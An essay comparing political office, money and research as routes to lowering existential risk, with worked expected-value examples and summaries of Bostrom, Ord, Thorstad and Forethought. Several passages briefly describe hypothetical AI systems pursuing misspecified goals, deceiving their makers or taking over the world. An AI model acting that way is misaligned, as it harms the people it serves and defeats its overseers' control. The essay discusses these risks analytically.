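# Political Power, Economic Influence or Conceptual Research: Which Most Reduces Existential Risk from Advanced Technology?

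## The three strategies and how each is supposed to lower the risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Over the past 25 years, a small field of philosophers, scientists, officials and donors has grown up around estimating and lowering these risks. Most of its members think the greatest risks come from technology, especially nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. They agree much less about how a person can best help. Some seek political power. Others seek money, or control of the firms that build dangerous technologies. A third group does research because they think a lack of understanding is the main obstacle.

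### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that the outcome either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential.

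Existential risk is a narrower category than it sounds, because a global catastrophe can kill vast numbers of people without permanently limiting humanity's future. Bostrom excludes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though it might destroy the cities attacked.

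Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, explains why the distinction matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far bigger, because the survivors of the lesser war could have descendants for another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length are at stake, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸ lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that lives add up and that a life counts the same whenever it happens. Bostrom argues that other moral views also favour reducing the risk, though how strongly varies.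 Because the calculation makes every real reduction look enormous, it doesn't help in choosing between political, economic and conceptual work.

Humanity could also lose its future without dying out. In Bostrom's 2013 classification, it might stagnate forever, reach advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without escape. A tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow therefore counts, which is a problem for any strategy of gathering power. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define such a catastrophe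 by how things turn out or by what one could have expected beforehand, and whether the loss is of potential or of expected value.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes can be existential risks too, but Bostrom and Ord both think that natural dangers account for little of the total risk. Humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that one of them ends the species in any given century is probably tiny. (Bostrom admits in the 2002 paper that this inference may be weaker because a species that had died out would not be around to make it.) The same argument can't be made about a technology that has existed for only eighty years or one that doesn't exist yet.

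Ord guesses that the existential risk over the coming century is 1 in 10,000 from naturally arising pandemics, 1 in 30 from engineered ones and 1 in 6 from all sources together, according to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gives 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. Ord says each number could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even that margin surprisingly narrow, and points out that Ord never says exactly which kinds of AI disaster the 1 in 10 includes. These figures are one careful person's judgements, useful for little more than putting the dangers in a rough order.

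### Why nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI

A full-scale nuclear war could bring down civilisation through its direct damage or its effect on the climate. In 2002, Bostrom called the climate effect poorly understood. Pathogens are dangerous because they spread by themselves. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open literature. The fear about advanced AI is that a system far more capable than people will pursue a goal its makers specified badly. Bostrom imagines a machine that is given a mathematical problem and kills the person who asked by turning the solar system into a calculating device.

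Nuclear weapons may not belong in this group. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, Ord says that no known scientific pathway leads from all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, although he expects the arsenals to grow. In *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours treats nuclear war as a "risk factor", something that makes other disasters more likely.

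The choice of strategy depends partly on who controls the dangerous technology. Nuclear bombs need fissile material, which is rare and expensive, so governments can guard it. Ord worries that a growing number of people can make a deadly pathogen, and that language models speed up that growth. Companies own the most capable AI systems.

### What each strategy changes

Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that nobody can exclude anyone else from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Bostrom argues that markets supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them, even a large country, gets only a small part of the benefit. Most of the beneficiaries aren't alive yet, so they can't pay. Somebody therefore has to act without much commercial incentive, or make others do so.

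Political power is the ability to make or change a state's binding decisions, by holding office, advising those who hold it or moving voters. Its distinctive feature is that it can compel people to comply. A law against an experiment binds every laboratory in the country, including those whose directors disagree with it. Similarly, a president can order US missiles taken off hair-trigger alert, which 80,000 Hours lists among worthwhile policy changes. Officers would then have more time to check a warning, and a false alarm would be less likely to start a war. Money and argument may help bring about the order, but they can't replace it. The strategy's weakness is that a country's laws don't bind other countries. Bostrom asks how much a national ban improves safety if less scrupulous countries carry on, and with some technologies a single defector could undo everyone else's work.

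Economic influence is the ability to change what others do through wealth, ownership, employment, purchasing or control of supplies. Donors, shareholders and executives have it, as do big customers, makers of scarce parts and staff whom a firm can't easily replace. It can affect a risk directly, as when the owner of a laboratory cancels a project, but its effect is often indirect. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord says the experts it funded helped convince the US government to create New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. The foundation then stopped this funding, and experts had to leave for other careers. Ord doesn't estimate how much those experts had influenced the government, and it is hard to know how much safety was lost when they left.

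Control of supplies can also work against safety. Ord observes that AI laboratories came to depend on corporate partners for vast amounts of computing power, and that in return the partners wanted quick products and more control over the agenda.

Conceptual research identifies risks, clarifies what matters and designs possible measures, mainly by argument and analysis. Part of it is macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits Bostrom with pioneering the field, which was a core focus of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers change what other people notice and which options they consider. For example, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". He argued in 2002 that even if nobody can stop a lucrative technology permanently,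 people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, and try to have vaccines, sensors and protective gear ready before the weapons they guard against. The idea protects people only if a ministry, company or foundation uses it to reorder its projects.

When judging research, it is easy to mistake a lower estimate of risk for a lower risk, and Ord's remarks on climate illustrate the difference. Emissions have stayed below the worst projections partly because people acted, and that lowered the risk. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes look less probable without changing anything in the atmosphere. Such a finding doesn't make anyone safer by itself, but it can free money and effort for dangers that deserve them more.

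Imaginative research, a close relative, is what novelists, war-gamers and organisers of emergency exercises do when they use scenarios, fiction and simulation games to discover what could happen and prepare for it. The case for it rests on Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so people must anticipate the danger and get their precautions right at the first attempt. His 2002 list of dangers includes "something unforeseen", and his list of remedies includes rehearsing emergency quarantines. The hope is that an official who has rehearsed the first week of a crisis will make better decisions in a real one. Covid gives a reason to doubt that simulations would persuade governments to spend more on precautions. Ord says that a catastrophe which upends daily life was almost unthinkable in 2019 and is now much easier to believe in, yet spending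 on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

Institution-building means creating bodies, rules or treaties that keep working after their founders leave. Any of the other strategies can use it to make their gains last. A minister's decision may last only until the next minister takes over, but an agency with a budget and a legal duty can outlast both ministers. 80,000 Hours suggests, for example, a senior government post for registering and responding to existential risks. But an institution can survive and still become less effective. Ord thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Covid, but was disappointed in them afterward. He relays the hypothesis that their skills had atrophied over decades without a test.

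The three strategies are separate from technical work, such as developing a vaccine or a better-behaved AI system, but they affect whether anyone does that work and whether anyone uses the results.

### Where the boundaries blur

A donor who funds a candidate for the US Congress has wealth but no office, so she starts with economic influence. But her gift is meant to work through a binding decision, which requires the candidate to win and then get something done. It makes sense to call this economic influence that buys a chance at political power, and to judge it as a political bet by asking how likely the candidate was to win and what the opponent would have done in the same seat.

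A civil servant who writes a theory of deterrence (an account of how threats of retaliation keep enemies from attacking) mixes the strategies differently. Although the state pays his salary, his theory is conceptual research while it sits in a journal. Once a defence minister adopts it as doctrine, it works through political power, and it may not lower the risk. Bostrom mentions the idea that a state can gain an advantage by deliberately making its technology or control systems risky, so as to pose a threat "that leaves something to chance". A government that acted on this idea might deter a war or end up in one by accident.

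A company that publishes safety research is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an AI firm finds a way to detect deception by its systems and publishes the method. The paper's analysis is conceptual research, while the experiments and code are technical work. The method could lower risk through ownership if the firm changes its own product, through purchasing if it refuses to buy from suppliers who don't use the method, or through the state if a regulator requires it. If the firm only publishes the paper, the effect depends on whether rivals read it and care. The firm may also hope to win customers or head off a law, so the word "safety" in the title is little help in classifying the work.

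Political power, economic influence and conceptual research describe the steps in an effort to reduce risk better than they describe the people involved. Most efforts use more than one of the three, and a single person can use several in a week. When someone claims that money did the most in some episode, it helps to know all the steps and which one would have failed without the money.

### How the question arose

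People began to argue about the choice between these routes on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, an early thread, framed the choice as a question about careers. The questions included how much a person would add beyond what the next applicant for the same job would have done, and whether a donation would do more good if the money were saved until better uses turned up. The replies leaned towards technology and money. One commenter proposed that a cooperating group of perhaps thirty people should all take high-risk, high-reward paths such as founding companies, because together they could expect to earn more than in steady jobs.

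Another commenter in the thread explained why self-interest wouldn't be enough to motivate activists. Suppose 1,000 activists together raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20%. Each one's average share is a hundredth of a percentage point. (The commenter divided by 10,000 instead of 1,000 and got a tenth of that, but the argument still holds.) Hardly anyone would give up a comfortable life to improve their own prospects so little. This is Bostrom's public-good problem applied to a single volunteer, and it means the movement would have to rely on people who put others first.

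*How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, sorted the options into meta-work (gathering money, skills and allies), strategy work (finding out what would help) and direct work (such as technical research and political action). The author acknowledged that the boundaries between these categories were unclear. A campaign to raise awareness might bring in funds for strategy work, which might lead to a recommendation for another awareness campaign, this time for political ends. Political action was still mostly hypothetical, and the author knew of no group pushing for regulation of advanced AI.

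That post listed making money first among the kinds of meta-work and sent readers to 80,000 Hours for advice on it. The later 80,000 Hours career guide puts research, government and nonprofit work first, and lists earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) under "other paths", with journalism and information security. 80,000 Hours thinks government roles sometimes offer a lot of influence for how hard they are to get. It also describes people who change routes, such as AI researchers who take their technical knowledge into policy, and warns that succeeding at both isn't always easy. It advises readers to choose by asking experts what most holds back progress on a problem, then working out what they could do about it.

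## How to tell which strategy does more

Looking for whatever most holds back progress on a problem is harder than it sounds. A donor with a million dollars to give, or a graduate choosing a job, needs to know what a little more of each kind of work would change now. Some people instead ask which kind has achieved the most so far, but that can be a poor guide to what more of it would achieve.

### Leverage at the margin

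Leverage is the change in risk per unit of money or labour added. To estimate it, one compares the future with the extra unit to the future without it, including how everyone else would react. Leverage depends heavily on what others have already done.

A strategy's track record gives only its average effect, the total effect divided by the total cost. Suppose a foundation spent $50 million training inspectors for a nuclear treaty that made the world much safer. The average is high, but if the treaty now has all the inspectors it can use, another $5 million will achieve almost nothing. The average can also understate what further work would achieve. Twenty years of fruitless lobbying have an average effect close to zero, but after an election a new minister may want exactly that proposal, and the next month of lobbying could achieve more than the previous twenty years.

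The risk researcher Seth Baum made this point part of a research plan in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (2015). He proposes to estimate the risks, then how far each action would lower them and at what cost, and finally how much each action adds to what people are already doing, which he calls "additionality". He expects the best action to vary from person to person because people's abilities and opportunities differ. So even a correct ranking of strategies for the world as a whole wouldn't settle what a particular virologist or senator should do.

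### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety measure would lower existential risk by *v* = 1 percentage point if someone adopted and built it. There is a chance *i* = 0.2 that researchers know a workable version. If they do, there is a chance *r* = 0.8 that somebody funds it. If they know it and somebody funds it, there is a chance *a* = 0.3 that a person with the authority to adopt it does so. The expected reduction in risk is

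*v* × *i* × *r* × *a* = 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048 percentage points,

or 4.8 basis points, a basis point being one hundredth of a percentage point. Very roughly, conceptual research raises *i*, economic influence raises *r* and political power raises *a*. Adding 0.1 to each in turn gives:

| What improves | New total (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *i*, from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
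| *r*, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| *a*, from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.016 |

Research increases the total most in this example because *i*, the factor for ideas, is the smallest. Raising a factor from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the total by 1.5, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.125.

Whether research is the best use of money also depends on what each gain costs. If the gain in *i* costs twice as much as the gain in *a*, the money that buys 0.016 points through authority buys only 0.012 through research. Funding would reduce risk more per dollar than authority only if the step in *r* cost less than three-eighths as much as the step in *a*.

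A strategy's track record can mislead us about what more of it would achieve. In the same example, suppose *r* was 0.2 ten years ago and donors raised it to 0.8. With the other factors at their present values, that increased the total reduction from 0.012 to 0.048, so three-quarters of today's reduction is due to donors. Yet making the funding certain would add only another 0.012. So a new donor might do better to pay for research or advocacy, even if past donors deserve the most credit.

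Because the factors multiply, progress on one raises the value of progress on the others. Adding 0.1 to both *i* and *a* doubles the total to 0.096, a gain of 0.048, while the gains from raising each one alone add up to only 0.040. If *i* were zero, more authority would not help at all.

I would be a mistake to trust such a calculation very far.

Authority does more only if *i* is above 0.15, and hardly anyone could tell a 15% chance from a 20% chance that researchers know how to prevent something that has never happened. The factors also affect one another. For example, a famous donor's grant may impress the minister, and then money raises *a* as well as *r*.

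### When routes substitute, and when a measure may backfire

Sometimes one route can substitute for another. Suppose the owner of the company that makes the dangerous product also has a 0.5 chance of adopting the measure, whatever the government does. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65, and the total rises to 0.104 points. Adding 0.1 to the government's chance now gains 0.008 points instead of 0.016, because half the time the owner would have acted anyway. Adding 0.1 to *i* gains 0.052, so research is now a much better choice even if it costs twice as much. Work on a route becomes more valuable as complementary routes improve and less valuable as its substitutes do.

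A measure may also do harm. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it lowers risk by one point and a 30% chance that it raises risk by one point. *v* then averages only 0.4, and the step in *a* gains 0.0064 points in the original version of the example. A study that showed whether the measure raises or lowers risk before anyone adopted it would be worth 0.0144, more than twice as much, provided that the people in charge listened. If the chance of harm were above one half, pushing for adoption would raise risk on average, and more powerful people would raise it more.

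Real proposals have this problem. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also let terrorists design much deadlier viruses sooner. Clancy finds that the benefits of science outweigh every forecast harm short of the end of civilisation.

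For the risk of extinction, Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them subject experts and half generalists with a good record on short-term questions. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the generalists'. In one version of his model, anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up if the experts are right, while only someone who puts a very high value on the long-run future should object if the generalists are. Clancy leans towards the generalists, but a donor who wants to make science agencies work better can't be sure whether *v* is positive or negative.

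Delaying advanced AI raises the same difficulty. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, separates "state risks", which build up while humanity remains vulnerable, from "step risks", which come all at once with an event such as the creation of an AI far more capable than people. He guesses that such an AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay then reduces the total risk if other dangers add less than a point that year. Natural dangers add about 0.0001 of a point. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies could add far more, and a well-behaved AI might have removed those dangers. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, so his method is more useful than his figures to someone deciding whether to campaign for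 delay.

### Who gets the credit

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort. It is the natural way to judge a decision, but it gives strange results when several people try to share the credit. Suppose a researcher designs a measure, a donor pays for it and a minister adopts it, and the project needed all three to succeed. Each person's counterfactual impact is then the whole effect, so if all three report it, their claims add up to three times the good they did together.

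The Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares add up to the whole. Each person's share is the difference they make on joining the project, averaged over every order in which the three could join. Nothing works until all three are there, so the last to join gets all the credit. Each person comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third.

Suppose a second donor would have paid if the first had refused. Each donor's counterfactual impact falls to zero, although the project still couldn't have gone ahead without money. If both donors count as contributors, each has a Shapley value of one-twelfth, while the researcher and the minister get five-twelfths each. That seems about right, because the researcher and the minister are scarcer than the donors.

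Each measure can lead to bad decisions. If the result is worth $1 million and each of the three contributors has to spend $600,000, counterfactual impact might persuade each of them that the spending is worthwhile, and together they would spend $1.8 million. But suppose two of them have already spent their money and can't get it back, and the third can complete the project for $400,000. She should do so, even though her Shapley share is worth only $333,000. Someone choosing what to do next should use counterfactual impact, while thinking hard about how others will respond. The Shapley value is better for adding up what a group has achieved. In real cases of joint credit, such as the New START treaty and the experts whom the MacArthur Foundation had funded, it is rarely clear which contributions were necessary.

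### What a basis point is worth

To weigh work on existential risk against other ways of doing good, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, calculated a threshold in 2023. A project that lowers existential risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars would be at least ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The calculation counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumes their numbers and quality of life will be similar to today's or slightly better. It also assumes a donor who cares only about the average result and doesn't mind a high chance of achieving nothing.

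In the invented example, suppose the step in *a* cost $1 billion and the step in *i* cost $2 billion. Authority would then yield 1.6 basis points per billion dollars, and research would yield 1.2. The threshold would fall between these two values.

Rethink Priorities based its calculations on twelve hypothetical scenarios, not on measurements of real projects. In two of them, a project has a 90% chance of making some difference, and the possible reductions in risk are the same. Raising the chance that the difference is good from 55% to 90% doubles the expected reduction from 0.8 to 1.6 basis points per billion dollars. A donor could therefore move a project across the threshold just by becoming more confident that it won't backfire. The result also depends on what the project is compared with. Under Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can suffer, campaigns against cages do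 as well as or better than the projects in most of the scenarios.

Government spending has to meet a lower standard. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since the world population is below 9 billion, these figures give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

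Shulman and Thornley then list measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce catastrophic risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit came at the end of the ten years and were discounted by 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of that would go to Americans alive today.

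Most of these assumptions are deliberately harsh. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, a higher value per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The weakest assumption is the 0.1-point reduction. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence about any particular measure. Their argument about pandemics is stronger. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures on their list cost less than that.

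The two yardsticks are so far apart that a programme can be good value for taxpayers but a poor choice for a philanthropist. Cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points for $400 billion works out at 0.025 basis points per billion. That is one-sixtieth of the Rethink Priorities threshold, even before allowing for the many catastrophes that would kill 5 billion people without being existential. The gap arises because a US agency will spend millions of dollars to save one American life, while a donor can save a life from malaria for several thousand.

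This is the best numerical argument for donors to seek influence over governments. Suppose a $100 million campaign raises the chance that Congress adopts the whole package by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.1 basis points, or 1 basis point per billion dollars of the donor's money, which is forty times the ratio for the package. But the campaign also commits taxpayers to an expected $4 billion. If that money counts as a cost, the fortyfold advantage disappears. Donors who leave it out need another reason to think the public spending is worthwhile, which Shulman and Thornley try to supply.

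They also advise against asking governments to act mainly for the sake of people who don't yet exist. Taken seriously, that goal could justify extremely high taxes for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote out any government that tried it. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk almost as much and could survive elections.

### Thorstad's objections

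The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) begins with Bostrom's calculation of the value of cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point. The calculation concerns the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, and Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. This seemingly small reduction would therefore require people to make the world around 100,000 times safer and keep it that safe for ten million centuries, which people alive today have little control over.

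Another mistake, in Thorstad's view, is to ignore the other dangers that would remain. He takes a well-known 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who consider spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% of its existing level. They assume that Earth could support 10 billion people for a million years. With one of their three ways of estimating the risk, the cost comes to between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. But people saved by biosecurity may die in some other catastrophe. If the total risk is 20% a century, Thorstad calculates, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Even the most favourable of the three ways of estimating the risk gives $250 to $1,000 on the same assumptions.

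Finally, he objects that these estimates neglect population dynamics. They assume a large, stable population far into the future, though standard demographic models imply a significant chance that it will fall to well below a billion.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *c*, and the same risk of extinction, *r* (no longer the chance of funding). If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of that century and everything after it is *c*/*r*. With a risk of 20%, that is five centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *c*/*r* = *fc*, which doesn't depend on the risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. In this model, a higher risk doesn't make the same fractional cut more valuable, because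 it also means a shorter future to save, although people who think the danger is enormous usually take its size as a reason to work on it.

Reducing risk this century is worth much more under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries, compared with half a century in the simple model. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. Its defenders must explain what would bring the risk down and keep it down.

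These objections weaken Bostrom's huge numbers more than they weaken the yardsticks above. Shulman and Thornley can make their case with people alive today, and Rethink Priorities looks less than two centuries ahead. When research, money and authority all serve the same measure, the objections shrink *v* for all three, so they don't favour any of them. They do matter for choosing between measures. In Thorstad's simple model, an institution that removed all the risk for five centuries would be worth five centuries, so more durable measures are worth more, but an institution would have to last extraordinarily long for its value to be astronomical.

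### Whether existential risk is the right target

Thorstad accepts the goal of reducing existential risk but disputes how valuable it is. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, questions the goal itself. It argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. According to the paper, people might also make the surviving future better or worse by amounts too small to count as a catastrophe, and these changes might last.

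Its main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, lowering the value of the future by 5%. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice. But if a future without it has a value of 1, greater safety adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05, leaving humanity worse off by 0.04. Forethought calls the 0.01 gain the action's "existential impact" and the 0.05 loss its "trajectory impact".

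Bostrom's rule would work if nearly all possible futures were either very good or nearly worthless, because then almost all that would matter is which kind we got. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. Forethought replies that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, so a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people would already be close to the best possible. Forethought finds this intuitive but thinks it is too weak to support the rule.

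The 5% in the example is made up, and nobody knows how to measure such a loss. The argument also depends on today's choices persisting for a very long time, a kind of claim that Thorstad doubts. Forethought replies that advanced AI, a world government or the division of resources in space could permanently lock in values and institutions, perhaps within this century. If that is even fairly likely, anyone comparing strategies needs to estimate both how much an action lowers the risk and how it affects the world that survives. The distinction matters most for political power, because people who use authority to prevent a disaster can also use it to impose permanent arrangements on everyone else. Forethought's suggestions include spreading power among several countries and companies, and making major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

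### When the work is done

Leverage also depends on timing. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about the future, so someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may discover that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks specific research done early might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

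Other considerations favour starting early. Course-setting means finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, and the sooner it turns, the less effort it wastes. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or gaining political influence, is useful for all the years that remain. Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord says an hour of early recruitment could plausibly produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. "Serial depth", the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next, is another reason not to leave everything until the end, though Ord is less sure about it.

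Ord splits each strategy into an early part and a late part. Early on, he favours macrostrategy and other research into which problems matter, along with building up money and political influence, which their owners can redirect when the danger becomes clearer. Later, he favours spending that money and influence and doing detailed research on specific measures. He allows exceptions for specific research that has to come early to show that a risk is credible, or to make the subject respectable enough for other academics to join in.

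In 2014 he could cite a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which left about 25 years to prepare. Forecasts have shortened since then. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

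A short timeline leaves less time for growth and self-improvement. If Ord's median is right, a political career that takes twelve years to bring real influence has about an even chance of doing so too late for transformative AI, though it could still help with pathogens or nuclear weapons. A person who already advises a minister, or a researcher who already understands the problem, can act at once. In the invented example, the relevant *i* and *a* are the ones people can change before the decision is made.

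Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the organisation calls a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, skilled people are probably scarcer than money, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Forethought therefore thinks direct work to prevent an AI takeover does the most good if this automation comes soon, while funding such work does the most good if automation comes in the middle of the next decade. Helping candidates for state or junior national offices does more good in the later cases, because the candidates have time to reach higher office. Efforts to improve the future beyond survival probably do the most good if the automation is more than ten years away.

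Some of these conclusions rest on speculative values. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% better if full automation came by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, if both dates are equally likely, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if he could cut the risk there by about 1.5 points. Few people could estimate their own effect that precisely.

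Because it is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, Ord recommends preparing for a range of dates. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more in case it comes early, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be planning too much around an early date. New research fields, organisations and government careers take years to mature, but some will still have time to make a difference.

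## Political power: holding office, advising governments and moving voters

The argument for seeking political power rests on three claims: only states can prohibit, license and inspect dangerous activities and make treaties about them; some serious risks can't be reduced much unless states use those powers; and additional effort, such as one more candidate or donation, can change how states use them.

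The claim about states is nearly right, though private bodies can do weaker versions of most of these things. In 1974, for example, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories held off until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. But the biologists couldn't have forced anyone to comply. Many firms that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, yet a customer whom one firm turns away can try another that doesn't check. A law can require every firm in a country to check, and a treaty can extend that requirement to other countries if the signatories comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, helped by the treaty's lack of inspectors.

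Reducing risk depends more on state powers for some technologies than for others. States own the nuclear weapons, so only states can dismantle them. Better masks and vaccines would give a lot of protection against pathogens without any ban, though laboratories would still need licences. An AI company can hold back its own model but can't stop a competitor from releasing one.

The claim about added effort is the hardest to support, and the evidence for it is different for each route into politics.

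### Elected office

80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012) estimates that about 3,100 living Britons, or 1 in 20,000, are, were or will be members of Parliament. The odds are far better for students at Oxford and Cambridge, which educated 28% of the new MPs of 2010 whose education was known. According to Cherwell's *Oxford Union ex-Presidents have 1 in 3 chance of being an MP*, 80,000 Hours also followed the people who led Oxford's student union and its debating society between 1974 and 1985, and found that about one in three of those who tried for Parliament got in. They had already won elections among ambitious students, so their success is weak evidence of anyone else's chances.

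80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* concerns an able Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) who is set on a political career. It estimates how much public spending that person can expect to direct, allowing for the likelihood of never winning a seat.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | The national budget |
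| Oxford PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | They make up about 5% of MPs and 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet |
| One able, committed graduate's share of that | 1/50 | About 200 British students a year take the course, and most don't plan a political career |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence over policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |

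Multiplying these gives £150 million. The 1/8 comes from halving three times. Half of all influence goes to the electorate, half of the rest to officials, regulators and international bodies, and half of what remains to other players in party politics.

80,000 Hours then reduces the £150 million because a politician can't use influence as freely as a philanthropist can use money. Someone with unusual aims has to bargain for support, which may reduce the value by up to three-quarters. Influence also works slowly, through precedents and changed expectations, which reduces the remainder by between half and four-fifths, depending on how specific the aims are. This leaves £7.5 million to £75 million over a career. The same method gives about £1 million to £10 million for Oxford and Cambridge graduates in general, if they intend to enter politics.

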